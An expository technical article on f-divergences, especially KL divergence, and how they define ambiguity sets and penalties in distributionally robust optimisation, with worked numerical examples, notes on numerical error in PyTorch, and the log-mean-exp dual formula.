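# Relative entropy and f-divergences: from a convex generator to ambiguity penalties in robust optimisation

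## The decision problem when the distribution is uncertain

An f-divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The best-known example is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which information theorists also call relative entropy, though some authors use that name for the whole family. These divergences are used in distributionally robust optimisation, where someone must choose an action whose result depends on chance but does not fully trust the probabilities. They want a choice that will still be tolerable if the probabilities are somewhat wrong, and the divergence measures how wrong the probabilities could be. The field has applications in inventory control, finance and machine learning.

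### Choosing by expected loss

Write x for the decision, Z for the uncertain outcome, and ℓ(x, Z) for the loss that follows from the pair. If the decision-maker knows the distribution P of Z, the textbook recipe is to weight each possible loss by its probability, add up, and take the decision with the smallest total:

min over x of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)]

Here E_P is the average under P. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces this formulation to 1955 work by Beale and by Dantzig. Training a machine-learning model to minimise its average loss on a data set uses the same idea.

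The standard example is the newsvendor, who must order papers before knowing the day's demand. Suppose a copy costs 4, sells for 10, and is worthless if left over. Ordering one more copy raises expected profit as long as the chance of selling it is above 0.4, so the best order is the 0.6 quantile of demand. With the prices fixed, the best order depends only on the demand distribution.

The calculations use a smaller problem with four equally likely outcomes. Decision A loses 1, 2, 3 or 10 depending on the outcome, and decision B loses 4.5 whatever happens. A's average loss is (1 + 2 + 3 + 10)/4 = 4, and its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is (9 + 4 + 1 + 36)/4 = 12.5. A therefore has the lower expected loss, by 0.5. But the outcome where A loses 10 contributes 2.5 of A's average loss of 4, so the comparison is sensitive to that outcome's probability.

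### Why the probabilities are in doubt

There are two reasons to distrust P. Ben-Tal (2019), in *Robust Optimization of Uncertain Optimization Problems Affected by Ambiguous Probability Distributions*, distinguishes estimation errors in measured quantities from prediction errors in quantities, such as future demands or prices, that do not yet exist when the problem is solved.

Estimation error is easy to underrate. Suppose the equal weights in the example came from four past observations, one of each outcome. The probability that a sample of four contains exactly one 10 is 0.42 if the true chance of a 10 is 0.25, and 0.35 if it is 0.4, so four observations barely distinguish the two cases. Yet at 0.4, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other three outcomes, A's expected loss is 5.2 and B is clearly better. Forty observations with ten 10s among them would be much more informative,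 since the probability of that result is 0.14 if the true chance is 0.25 and 0.02 if it is 0.4.

Optimisation makes this worse, because the decision-maker picks the decision with the lowest estimated loss. If ten decisions all have a true expected loss of 4, and their estimates are scattered a little above and below that, the estimate for the chosen decision is almost certainly too low. Kuhn and colleagues point out that several communities have found this effect separately, including decision analysts, who call it the optimizer's curse, and machine learning researchers, who call it overfitting.

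More data reduces estimation error but does not correct for a future that differs from the past. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) describes demand whose mean and variance keep changing, so even a confidence interval computed from historical data can become outdated. Someone with ten thousand old observations may know last year's distribution almost exactly and still have the wrong one for next year.

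### Guarding against the worst case

One response is classical robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and chooses the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. A can lose at most 10 and B at most 4.5, so this method chooses B. It would still choose B if the loss of 10 had a one-in-a-million chance, which is why people complain that the approach is too conservative.

Distributionally robust optimisation takes the worst case over probability distributions instead of over outcomes. The decision-maker specifies a set of distributions that might be the true one, then chooses the decision whose largest expected loss over that set is smallest. Uncertainty about the true distribution is called ambiguity, and the set is called the ambiguity set. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the two older approaches are its extremes. The criterion reduces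 to ordinary expected loss when the set contains only the true distribution, and to the loss from the worst outcome when it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes.

In 1958 Herbert Scarf solved a newsvendor problem for the worst-case distribution, assuming only the mean and variance of demand. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), used bets on urns to argue that reasonable people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler explained this behaviour with a theory of worst-case expected utility in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), published as a journal article in 1989. Delage and Ye later gave optimising against the worst-case distribution the name distributionally robust optimisation. Around 2013 researchers began to define the set of possible distributions by a distance from a reference distribution.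 Ben-Tal, den Hertog and three co-authors did so with f-divergences in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*.

The urns explain why anyone would accept a worst-case rule in the first place. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, the other 100 red and black balls in a proportion nobody reveals, and a correct bet pays $100. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but they preferred the urn with the known mix for red and also for black. No probabilities fit that pattern. Red in the mystery urn would have to be less likely than one half, and so would black, and the two must add up to 1. (He gathered these answers informally, though he cited a nearly identical experiment by Chipman in support.)

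Ellsberg's own explanation was that people also consider how good their information is. He proposed scoring each action by a weighted average of its expected payoff under one's best-guess distribution, with weight ρ, and its worst expected payoff among the distributions that still seem reasonable, with weight 1 − ρ. Take an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are yellow or black in unknown proportion, with a prize worth 6. A bet on red has an expected value of 2 whatever the mix of yellow and black. A bet on yellow also has a best-guess value of 2, but its worst case is 0, so it scores 0.5 when ρ is a quarter and 1.5 when growing confidence has raised ρ to three quarters. Ellsberg did not want ρ to be zero in general, because looking only at the worst case would ignore judgments that have evidence behind them.

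He also set out the obvious objection that the best guess already gives the bad possibilities the weight they deserve, so counting them again is double-counting. His conservative decision-maker answers that the rule favours actions whose expected value does not depend much on which distribution is right, while giving up little expected value under the best guess. Whether the objection holds depends on whether a single distribution can represent everything a person knows, including how unreliable that knowledge is. The objection is strong when P is somebody's considered judgment, but much weaker when P is four data points with a quarter of the weight each, since nobody has put any judgment into that P.

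Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the pure worst-case version from conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. Two of the conditions are distinctive. First, if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same certain outcome must not reverse the preference. Second, someone who is indifferent between two gambles must find a mixture of them at least as good, since mixing can provide a hedge. These conditions and some standard ones, such as a consistent ranking, hold exactly when the person behaves as if holding a set of distributions and ranking each gamble by its lowest expected utility over that set. Loss is utility with the sign flipped, so this is the worst-case expected loss described above. The set comes from the person's preferences, and the theorem does not show how to construct it from data.

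Scarf's recipe was to admit every demand distribution with a given mean and variance. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, lay out his solution, which fits on one line. Let m be the mean of demand, s its standard deviation, and η = 1 − cost/price. Then, unless η is very small (in which case it is best to order nothing), the robust order is

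m + (s/2) · (2η − 1)/√(η(1 − η))

With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and the prices used earlier, η is 0.6 and the formula gives 104 copies. A newsvendor who assumed normal demand would order 105, so if demand is normal, the robust order loses almost no expected profit. The worst-case distribution behind the 104 is odd, though, because demand takes only two values, about 84 with probability 0.6 and about 124 with probability 0.4. If a copy cost only 0.1, η would rise to 0.99 and the robust order would be about 198, compared with 147 for normal demand.

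Wang, Glynn and Ye object that a decision guarding against such unrealistic distributions may do poorly under the likely ones. Das and colleagues answer that the order quantity is what matters, and that Scarf's quantity is also optimal for a smooth, heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. That is a fair defence for a shop that must not run out, but it does not help someone with a long record of well-behaved demand. The general problem, according to Kuhn and colleagues, is that very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined by those two values always contains implausible distributions, however much data there is to rule them out.

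### Distributions near a reference

The alternative is to start from one distribution and admit only its neighbours. The starting point is the reference distribution P, usually the observed data with equal weight on each point. For any alternative distribution Q, the density ratio t is how many times more likely an outcome is under Q than under P. Take the Q from the sampling calculation, which gives the bad outcome a chance of 0.4:

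| Loss under A | Weight in P | Weight in Q | Density ratio t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 |

The ratios average to 1 under P because the weights in Q add up to 1. Multiplying each loss by its ratio and averaging under P gives the average loss under Q, which is (0.8 + 1.6 + 2.4 + 16)/4 = 5.2.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. For example, the square function takes the values 0 and 4 at 0 and 2, which average 2, while its value at the midpoint is only 1. An f-divergence D(Q, P) measures how far Q is from P by averaging, under P, a convex function of the density ratio t. This function is called the generator, and it is zero at t = 1. If Q equals P, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Spreading the ratios out around 1 can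 only increase the divergence or leave it unchanged.

Fix a radius r, and the ambiguity set is the ball of all distributions Q with D(Q, P) no larger than r. The decision problem in ball form is

min over x of max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)]

At r = 0 the ball contains only P, and A wins as before. With the KL divergence, a large enough ball contains the distribution that puts all its weight on the 10, and the decision again depends only on the worst outcome. Kuhn and colleagues stress that this adjustable size is the advantage of such balls over sets built from means and variances. If P approaches the true distribution as data accumulate, the radius can shrink to zero along with the estimation error. That reason for shrinking it does not apply when the concern is that the true distribution may change.

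A ball has an edge, and that is its weak point. It protects against everything inside and promises nothing about a true distribution that lies just outside, the situation that *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* labels misspecification. The penalty form has no edge. The adversary may choose any Q at all but pays a price λ, the penalty weight, for each unit of divergence:

min over x of max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)] − λ · D(Q, P) }

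A larger λ gives less robustness because it penalises departures from P more heavily, whereas a larger r gives more. Take the Q in the table. With the common generator (t − 1)²/2, its divergence from P is 0.06. Moving from P to Q raises A's expected loss by 1.2. At λ = 5 the penalty is 0.3, which leaves the adversary a net gain of 0.9. A's worst-case penalised loss is therefore at least 4.9, so A loses to B, whose loss is 4.5 under every Q. At λ = 20 the penalty is 1.2, which cancels the gain. This Q alone doesn't show that A is better, because the adversary could choose a smaller shift with a smaller penalty.

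With an f-divergence like KL, the adversary in both forms can only reweight outcomes that already have positive probability under P. If P is the empirical distribution, the adversary cannot give any probability to a loss of 15 that never appeared in the data. People who worry about such losses tend to prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move between outcomes and how far.

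For A and B, the question is how large r must be, or how small λ, before doubt about the four equal weights makes B the better choice. Moving a little probability onto the 10 reverses the ranking, but there are many ways to move it, and the generator determines which of them is the smallest change.

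## Building a divergence from a convex generator

A larger shift than the earlier one shows more clearly how generators differ. Let Q = (0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.55), while P still gives each outcome 0.25. The loss of 10 is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, and A's expected loss rises from 4 to 6.5. The density ratios are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.2. Authors differ slightly on which convex functions can serve as the generator, written φ from here on.

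### Conditions on the generator

Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, use one of the stricter versions. They are among the authors who call the whole family relative entropy, and they define it as

D(Q, P) = E_P[φ(t)]

whenever Q gives no probability to events that have probability zero under P, and +∞ otherwise. They require φ to be nonnegative, strictly convex and lower semicontinuous, and they let it take the value +∞.

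Zhu and colleagues do not include φ(1) = 0 in their conditions on φ. The function t log t − t + 2 meets all their conditions, yet it puts P at a divergence of 1 from itself. This does no harm in the penalty form, which they solve, because it raises the penalty on every Q by the same λ and leaves the worst Q and the best decision unchanged. In the ball form, however, a ball of radius 0.5 would be empty, so anyone who uses the definition there needs to add φ(1) = 0.

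Convexity ensures that D, like a distance, is never negative. The ratios average to 1 under P, and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so D(Q, P) is at least φ(1) = 0. Convexity also ensures that a ball containing two distributions contains every mixture of them. The non-convex function √|t − 1|, which is zero at 1 and positive elsewhere, doesn't guarantee this. With this function, a distribution with ratios (1.36, 0.64, 1, 1) scores 0.3, and so does one with ratios (1, 1, 1.36, 0.64). If a fair coin toss decides which of the two produces the outcome, the combined distribution has ratios of 1.18 and 0.82 and scores 0.42. A ball of radius 0.3 would therefore contain both distributions but not their mixture, which makes little sense if the ball is meant to describe doubt about which one is right. It would also make the worst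 case much harder to compute.

Strict convexity means that the graph of φ has no straight stretches. Jensen's inequality is then an equality only if all the ratios are the same, so D is zero only when Q = P. If φ were instead a convex function that is zero for every ratio between 0.5 and 2 and rises outside that range, D would also be zero for the earlier Q, whose ratios are 0.8 and 1.6. The adversary could then raise A's expected loss to 5.2 without penalty, however large λ was.

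For a convex φ that is finite at every positive t, lower semicontinuity only concerns the value at t = 0: φ(0) must not exceed the limit of φ(t) as t falls to 0. Suppose we set φ(0) to 5 for the KL generator, whose limit is 1. Then Q = (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would have a divergence of 1.29 from the uniform distribution, while distributions that give the first outcome a tiny positive weight and split the rest equally would have divergences just under 0.29. A ball of radius 0.3 would contain those distributions but not their limit Q. For a decision that loses 0 in the first outcome and 1 in the others, the adversary could bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to 1, but no worst distribution would exist.

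Kuhn and colleagues credit the construction to Csiszár's papers of 1963 and 1967 and to a 1966 paper by Ali and Silvey. They require only that φ be convex and lower semicontinuous, with φ(1) = 0 and φ = +∞ for negative t. It need not be strictly convex or nonnegative. These conditions admit the total variation distance, whose generator |t − 1|/2 consists of two straight lines. Total variation is still zero only when Q = P, because its generator has a kink at 1 and is positive everywhere else, so strict convexity is sufficient but not necessary for this property. The weaker conditions also admit φ(t) = 0 for every t ≥ 0, which makes the divergence between any two distributions zero. Anyone who invents a generator therefore has to check separately that its divergence is zero only when Q = P.

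Because the generator of total variation is piecewise linear, the worst distribution need not be unique. Take decision A with λ = 9. Moving probability from the loss of 1 to the loss of 10 raises both the expected loss and the penalty by 9 per unit, so the adversary does equally well by moving none of that 0.25, all of it, or any amount in between. With a strictly convex generator, there is at most one worst Q.

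### Recovering KL

The KL divergence comes from φ(t) = t log t − t + 1, with natural logarithms throughout. The first derivative of this function is log t, which is zero at t = 1, and the second derivative is 1/t, which is positive. So φ is strictly convex, and its smallest value is φ(1) = 0. At t = 0, t log t is zero by convention, which gives φ(0) = 1. Write p and q for the probabilities of one outcome under P and Q, so that t = q/p, and add up over outcomes:

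D(Q, P) = Σ p · [(q/p) log(q/p) − q/p + 1]

= Σ q log(q/p) − Σ q + Σ p

= Σ q log(q/p)

Because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the last step leaves the usual formula for KL(Q, P), the average under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio.

The terms −t + 1 therefore vanish from the total, and plain t log t gives the same divergence. As Peyré (2026), in *Why KL belongs to two divergence families*, notes, this is true of every f-divergence. Adding c(t − 1) to a generator changes nothing, whatever the constant c, because t − 1 averages to zero under P. The individual terms do change, however:

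| A's loss | Q | t | t log t | t log t − t + 1 | Reverse KL | Half chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | −0.367 | 0.233 | 0.316 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | −0.306 | 0.094 | 0.111 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.8 | −0.179 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 1.735 | 0.535 | 0.412 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.215 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

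Both KL columns average 0.221, but three of the four entries under t log t are negative. Negative terms like these regularly confuse people. In the forum thread *Negative values in unreduced kl_div result*, a user of the machine learning library PyTorch asks whether they are a bug. They are not, because only the total has to be nonnegative.

The same trick lets us require a nonnegative generator without restricting the choice of divergence. Any convex φ with φ(1) = 0 lies on or above its tangent line at t = 1. If the slope there is s, subtracting s(t − 1) leaves the divergence unchanged and produces a generator that is never negative. For t log t the slope is 1, so the new generator is t log t − t + 1. The extra terms only matter when the weights do not add up to 1, as can happen partway through a numerical calculation. If every weight in Q is half the corresponding weight in P, then t log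 t gives −0.347 and the new generator gives 0.153. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) requires φ ≥ 0 for this case. In SciPy, a library for scientific computing, the function kl_div includes the extra terms and rel_entr leaves them out.

Papers also scale these divergences differently. The total variation of 0.30 is the largest gap between the probabilities P and Q give to any event, here 0.55 against 0.25 for the loss of 10. Peyré's book drops the factor of one half and would give 0.60. Kuhn and colleagues use (t − 1)² for chi-square, which gives 0.50, while ½(t − 1)² gives 0.25. A radius copied between these conventions without rescaling is wrong by a factor of two.

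### Swapping the arguments and adding new outcomes

Most f-divergences change when P and Q trade places. The swapped divergence is still an f-divergence, though, with a different generator. Averaging φ(p/q) under Q gives Σ q φ(p/q), which equals Σ p · t φ(1/t), so the new generator is tφ(1/t). For KL it works out as

t · [(1/t) log(1/t) − 1/t + 1] = t − 1 − log t

This is the generator of reverse KL, KL(P, Q), which equals 0.215 in the example. Total variation stays the same when its arguments are swapped. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the reference distribution can always be kept in the second position without loss of generality, because changing the generator has the same effect as swapping the arguments.

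When P is the empirical distribution of the data, reverse KL measures how much less likely the data are under Q than under P. The four observations were one of each outcome, so their probability under Q is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 2.2 = 0.42 times their probability under P. This ratio equals exp(−4 × 0.215), where 4 is the sample size and 0.215 is the reverse KL. For discrete outcomes, a ball in reverse KL therefore contains exactly the distributions under which the data are at least some fixed fraction as likely as under P. With forty observations, ten of each outcome, the data would be about 5,500 times less likely under the same Q than under P.

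KL and reverse KL are close for this Q, but they come apart when one distribution gives an outcome little or no weight. Two numbers determine what happens. One is φ(0), the cost when Q removes all the probability from an outcome that P considers possible. The other is the growth rate of φ, the limit of φ(t)/t as t goes to infinity:

| Divergence | Generator | φ(0) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
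| KL | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | ∞ |
| Reverse KL | t − 1 − log t | ∞ | 1 |
| Half chi-square | (t − 1)²/2 | 1/2 | ∞ |
| Total variation | half the gap between t and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An outcome contributes pφ(q/p) to the divergence, which equals qφ(t)/t with t = q/p. As p shrinks towards zero with q fixed, t goes to infinity and the contribution tends to q times the growth rate of φ, which is the limit of φ(t)/t. The general definition in Kuhn and colleagues therefore has an extra term for probability that Q places where P has none, equal to the growth rate times that probability. If the growth rate is infinite, as it is for KL, any such probability makes the divergence infinite, so the adversary is confined to outcomes that are possible under P.

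Suppose the adversary puts probability 0.1 on the unseen loss of 15 and scales the four observed outcomes down to 0.225 each. The KL and half chi-square divergences are infinite. Reverse KL is 0.105, of which the extra term supplies 0.1, and total variation is 0.1. Zhu and colleagues' definition makes all four infinite. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and their co-authors also excluded new outcomes in 2013, and much of the literature does the same. So two papers can use the same generator but define different balls.

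The speed of growth matters even when P gives the outcome a tiny probability. If P gives it one in a million and Q gives it 0.1, the outcome contributes about 1.05 to KL and 5,000 to half chi-square, but only 0.1 to reverse KL. When the growth rate is finite, losses have no upper limit and the definition allows new outcomes, the adversary can put a little probability on an enormous loss for a bounded penalty, so the worst case is infinite at every λ. Using total variation or reverse KL to cover unseen outcomes therefore requires an upper limit on the loss.

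Since φ(0) = ∞ for reverse KL, the divergence grows without limit as Q's weight on an observed outcome falls to zero. Every distribution in a reverse KL ball therefore gives each observed outcome positive weight. A KL ball can include distributions that drop an observed outcome if its radius is large enough. For example, (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has a KL divergence of log(4/3) ≈ 0.288 from P.

### Merging outcomes

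Suppose we record only whether the loss was 10 or smaller. The first three outcomes become one, with probability 0.75 under P and 0.45 under Q, so its ratio is 0.6. This is the P-weighted average of the three old ratios, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For a convex φ, the value at an average is no larger than the average of the values, so merging outcomes can lower an f-divergence but never raise it. Here KL falls from 0.221 to 0.204 and half chi-square from 0.25 to 0.24. Total variation stays at 0.30 because its generator is a straight line over the three old ratios.

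Grouping data can make the radius of a divergence ball too small. Suppose someone measures the divergence between last year's and this year's demand from histograms with wide bins, then uses it as the radius of a ball of distributions over exact demand. The ball may not contain this year's distribution.

If the three ratios had been equal, merging the outcomes would not have changed the divergence. So for every generator, scaling the other three outcomes down in proportion, to 0.15 each, gives the loss of 10 a probability of 0.55 with the smallest possible divergence. The adversary usually accepts a larger divergence. A loss of 3 is worse than a loss of 1, so taking extra probability from the mildest outcome raises the expected loss. How much extra the adversary takes depends on the generator, and we can calculate it using the convex conjugate of φ.

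We can also use merging to prove a form of Pinsker's inequality, which says that total variation is at most √(KL/2). Peyré's book proves it this way. If we merge all outcomes into an event and its complement, a short calculation shows that the KL between the two merged distributions is at least twice the squared gap between the event's probabilities under Q and P. Merging cannot raise the divergence, so the full KL is at least this large too. This holds for every event, and total variation is the largest such gap, so the inequality follows. In the example, the bound is 0.332 and the actual total variation is 0.30. A KL radius of 0.02 guarantees that no event's probability moves by more than 0.1, which is often easier to judge than the radius itself.

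The same argument gives joint convexity. Suppose a fair coin chooses between two pairs, (Q₁, P₁) and (Q₂, P₂), and we record both the coin and the outcome. The divergence between the recorded distributions is the average of the two separate divergences. Discarding the coin result merges outcomes, so the divergence between the two mixtures is at most that average. Peyré's book proves the same result by showing that pφ(q/p) is jointly convex in p and q.

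The adversary's problem needs only convexity in Q. This makes the penalised loss concave in Q and ensures that any mixture of two distributions in the ball is also in the ball, a property that √|t − 1| lacked. Convexity in both arguments helps when the reference is a mixture. For example, if a company pools the sales records of two equally large shops, the divergence between the pooled distributions of future and past sales is at most the average of the two shops' divergences.

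Relabelling the outcomes does not change an f-divergence. The divergence is the same whether the weight of 0.55 is on the loss of 3 or the loss of 10, provided the other weights change in the same way. This is because the generator's only input is the ratio of the probabilities at each outcome, so the divergence does not depend on how similar the outcomes are to each other.

### KL and the Bregman divergences

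KL also belongs to a second family, which goes back to Lev Bregman. To build a member, take a convex function F, draw its tangent at p, and measure how far F lies above that tangent at q. Then add up over outcomes:

Σ [F(q) − F(p) − F′(p)(q − p)]

With F(x) = x²/2, this is half the sum of squared differences, which is 0.0625 in the example. With F(x) = x log x − x, each term becomes q log(q/p) − q + p, and the terms sum to KL. More generally, the generator can be a convex function Φ of the whole distribution that need not be a sum over outcomes.

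*Information Measures* (2014), by Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, proves that an f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence must be a nonnegative multiple of KL. Peyré's article states a version of this result for smooth generators and general distributions with densities.

The idea of the proof is to hold P fixed and ask how sharply the divergence curves as Q moves. In a Bregman divergence, P enters only through a constant and a tangent, and neither has any curvature. So the curvature at Q depends on Q alone. In an f-divergence, one outcome's term pφ(q/p) has second derivative φ″(q/p)/p with respect to q. If the divergence is in both families, this must be the same for every p. Setting p = q shows that it must equal φ″(1)/q, and therefore

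φ″(t) = φ″(1)/t

Integrating twice gives a multiple of t log t − t + 1, plus a term c(t − 1) that does not change the divergence. Half chi-square fails the test because its second derivative, 1/p, depends on p. It is 4 when p is 0.25 and 2 when p is 0.5.

The argument skips over the fact that q cannot change for one outcome alone, because probabilities add up to 1. Moving probability between two outcomes adds their curvatures. With three or more outcomes this is easy to get around, since p can change for one of the two while it changes for a third outcome to compensate. With only two outcomes, the condition allows an extra term C/(t − 1) in φ″. But C must be zero, because otherwise that term would go to minus infinity on one side of t = 1 and φ would not be convex. Earlier proofs needed at least five outcomes, then at least three, before Jiao, Courtade and colleagues proved the two-outcome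 case.

KL belongs to both families, which is useful in computation. Many algorithms improve Q step by step and add a penalty that keeps each new Q close to the previous one. If that penalty and the robustness penalty are both KL, they combine into a single KL penalty centred on a weighted geometric average of P and the previous Q, rescaled to sum to 1.

### Computing KL without rounding errors

PyTorch's function, also named kl_div, reverses the usual order of the arguments, so computing KL(Q, P) requires log P as the first argument and Q as the second. By default it also averages over every entry, which would give 0.055 for the example, a quarter of the true 0.221. The setting "batchmean" gives 0.221, provided the four probabilities form one row of a two-dimensional array.

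Rounding is a subtler problem. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested PyTorch on 8.5 million inputs for which they had computed the correct answers to guaranteed accuracy. When the true divergence was near 10⁻⁷, more than 85% of the 32-bit results for single-variable distributions with ordinary parameters were off by at least 1%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same happened near 10⁻³. At still smaller divergences, about 30% of the 32-bit results were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

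The cause is cancellation. If Q and P differ by a relative amount δ, their KL divergence is of order δ², but the usual formulas add and subtract numbers of order δ or even 1. For example, Yang and colleagues consider exponential distributions with rates 1 and 1.0001. Their divergence is r − 1 − log r ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹, where r is the ratio of the rates. In 32-bit arithmetic r − log r rounds to exactly 1, so the library returns 0.

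Yang and colleagues deliberately sampled many tiny divergences, so these error rates do not reflect ordinary use. For divergences between 0.1 and 1, only 0.1% of the 32-bit results were off by 1% or more, so a value like 0.221 is safe. Numerical error becomes a problem when Q is very close to P, which in robust optimisation means a small radius or a large λ. It is unlikely to matter for a radius of 0.01 in 64-bit arithmetic, but it is a concern when training a neural network in 16-bit arithmetic with divergences around 10⁻³.

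The standard advice is to replace negative results with zero, but this hides only errors that make the result negative. For one pair of nearby beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about an unknown probability, PyTorch returned a plausible-looking 0.31 when the true divergence was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

Even when Yang and colleagues evaluated the same formulas on the 32-bit inputs in 64-bit arithmetic, 7 to 51% of the results were still significantly wrong in 22 of the 23 configurations. Their standard for "significantly wrong" is strict and includes errors of roughly one part in a million, as well as results with the wrong sign.

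A better repair is to rewrite the formula so that it adds only nonnegative terms, as the −t + 1 in the KL generator ensures. Terms from different outcomes then cannot cancel. Cancellation can still occur within a term when t is close to 1, so Yang and colleagues calculate each term from a series whose first term is close to (t − 1)²/2, and they compute t − 1 accurately. The rewritten formulas removed over 97% of the significant errors without higher-precision arithmetic. On a graphics processor they took 2.4 to 5.9 times as long as the originals for five of the seven distribution families timed, and longer for the other two.

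No formula can recover information lost when its inputs were rounded. Language models produce raw scores, called logits, which software converts into probabilities, and in 16-bit arithmetic many of those probabilities round to zero. Yang and colleagues compared a language model with a near-identical copy stored at 8-bit precision. PyTorch's function understated the average divergence by 19%, and a corrected version using the same rounded probabilities overstated it by 16.5%. Computing the divergence directly from the logits gave the right answer.

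Errors this small can still affect training. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found that standard code gives a "student" network a nonzero gradient even when its logits equal those of the "teacher" it should copy. Yang and colleagues started students as exact copies of their teachers, so that any movement had to come from rounding. The student drifted in all 2,160 runs with PyTorch's functions and in none of the 720 runs with their logit-based version. In the worst setting, with 16-bit numbers, the largest vocabulary and a high learning rate, the student's top prediction ended up differing from its teacher's 97% of the time. In 32-bit arithmetic with a learning rate a hundred times lower, the disagreement stayed below 1%. The experiment covers only identical starts, so it does not show how much the same error matters when the student still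 has something to learn.

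## Solving for the worst distribution

In the penalty form, every candidate decision requires its own search for the worst distribution Q. That search has three free dimensions with four outcomes and 9,999 with ten thousand data points. Convex duality reduces it to a search over one number, however many outcomes there are, and the solution also gives the worst Q.

### Reducing the search to one number

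Fix a decision, write ℓ for its loss, and let V be its worst-case penalised loss. In terms of the density ratio t,

V = max over t ≥ 0 with E_P[t] = 1 of E_P[tℓ − λφ(t)]

Without the condition E_P[t] = 1, the adversary could choose the ratio for each outcome separately, which would be easy. So we trade the condition for a price. Pick any number η. Because the ratios of every Q average to 1, subtracting ηt inside the average and adding η outside changes nothing:

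E_P[tℓ − λφ(t)] = η + E_P[t(ℓ − η) − λφ(t)]

Now let the adversary choose any nonnegative ratios, whether or not they average to 1. The extra freedom can only raise the maximum, and the adversary can now maximise one outcome at a time. For an outcome with loss ℓ, the best it can do is

max over t ≥ 0 of {t(ℓ − η) − λφ(t)} = λ · max over t ≥ 0 of {t · (ℓ − η)/λ − φ(t)} = λφ*((ℓ − η)/λ)

Here φ* is the convex conjugate of φ, and φ*(s) is the largest value of st − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. For every η, therefore,

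V ≤ η + λE_P[φ*((ℓ − η)/λ)]

The argument so far does not use the convexity of φ, so the bound holds for any generator. The η that minimises the right-hand side gives the best bound.

To see when the two sides are equal, look at the ratio t that attains φ*(s). It is also the slope of φ* at s, since raising s by a tiny ε raises st − φ(t) by εt. The slope of the right-hand side in η is then 1 minus the average ratio. At the minimum this slope is zero, so the ratios average to 1 and belong to a genuine distribution. That distribution attains the bound, and we get

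V = min over η of {η + λE_P[φ*((ℓ − η)/λ)]}

This step needs convexity. With a nonnegative, strictly convex generator, every ratio is at most 1 when η is above the largest loss and at least 1 when η is below the smallest loss. The ratios change continuously with η, so their average equals 1 for some η in between. If the generator has linear pieces, several ratios may be equally good for some outcomes, and we can choose among them to make the average 1. If the generator is not convex, the best ratio can jump, and the average may never equal 1. With the non-convex function √|t − 1| and λ = 5, the adversary can raise A's penalised loss only to 4.08, but the formula gives 6.25.

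With finitely many outcomes, the only further condition for equality is that φ is finite on both sides of 1, so that the total probability could move slightly up or down without an infinite penalty. All the generators in this report's tables meet this condition.

### KL and the log-mean-exp

For the KL generator, the slope of st − t log t + t − 1 in t is s − log t, which is zero at t = e^s. Substituting this ratio gives φ*(s) = e^s − 1, and the right-hand side becomes

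η + λE_P[exp((ℓ − η)/λ)] − λ

The ratios exp((ℓ − η)/λ) average to 1 when η = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]. The last two terms then cancel, so the worst-case value is η itself:

V = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]

This is the log-mean-exp. The worst distribution multiplies each probability p by exp(ℓ/λ) and rescales so that the total is 1:

q* = p · exp(ℓ/λ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]

For decision A at λ = 5:

| A's loss | exp(loss/5) | Density ratio t | Weight in the worst Q |
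|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 7.39 | 2.48 | 0.62 |

The exponentials average 2.98, whose logarithm is 1.092, and five times that is 5.46. The definition gives the same value, since A's expected loss under the worst Q is 7.01 and the penalty is five times the divergence of 0.309, or 1.55. The value 5.46 is also η, and the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the loss exceeds η. Only the loss of 10 is above 5.46, so only that outcome gains probability.

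As λ grows, the log-mean-exp falls towards the mean of 4. As λ shrinks, it rises towards the largest loss, and for very small λ it is close to 10 − λ log 4. Small λ also causes overflow. At λ = 0.01, for example, exp(10/λ) is too large for 64-bit arithmetic. Subtracting the largest loss from every loss before taking exponentials, and adding it back at the end, prevents this.

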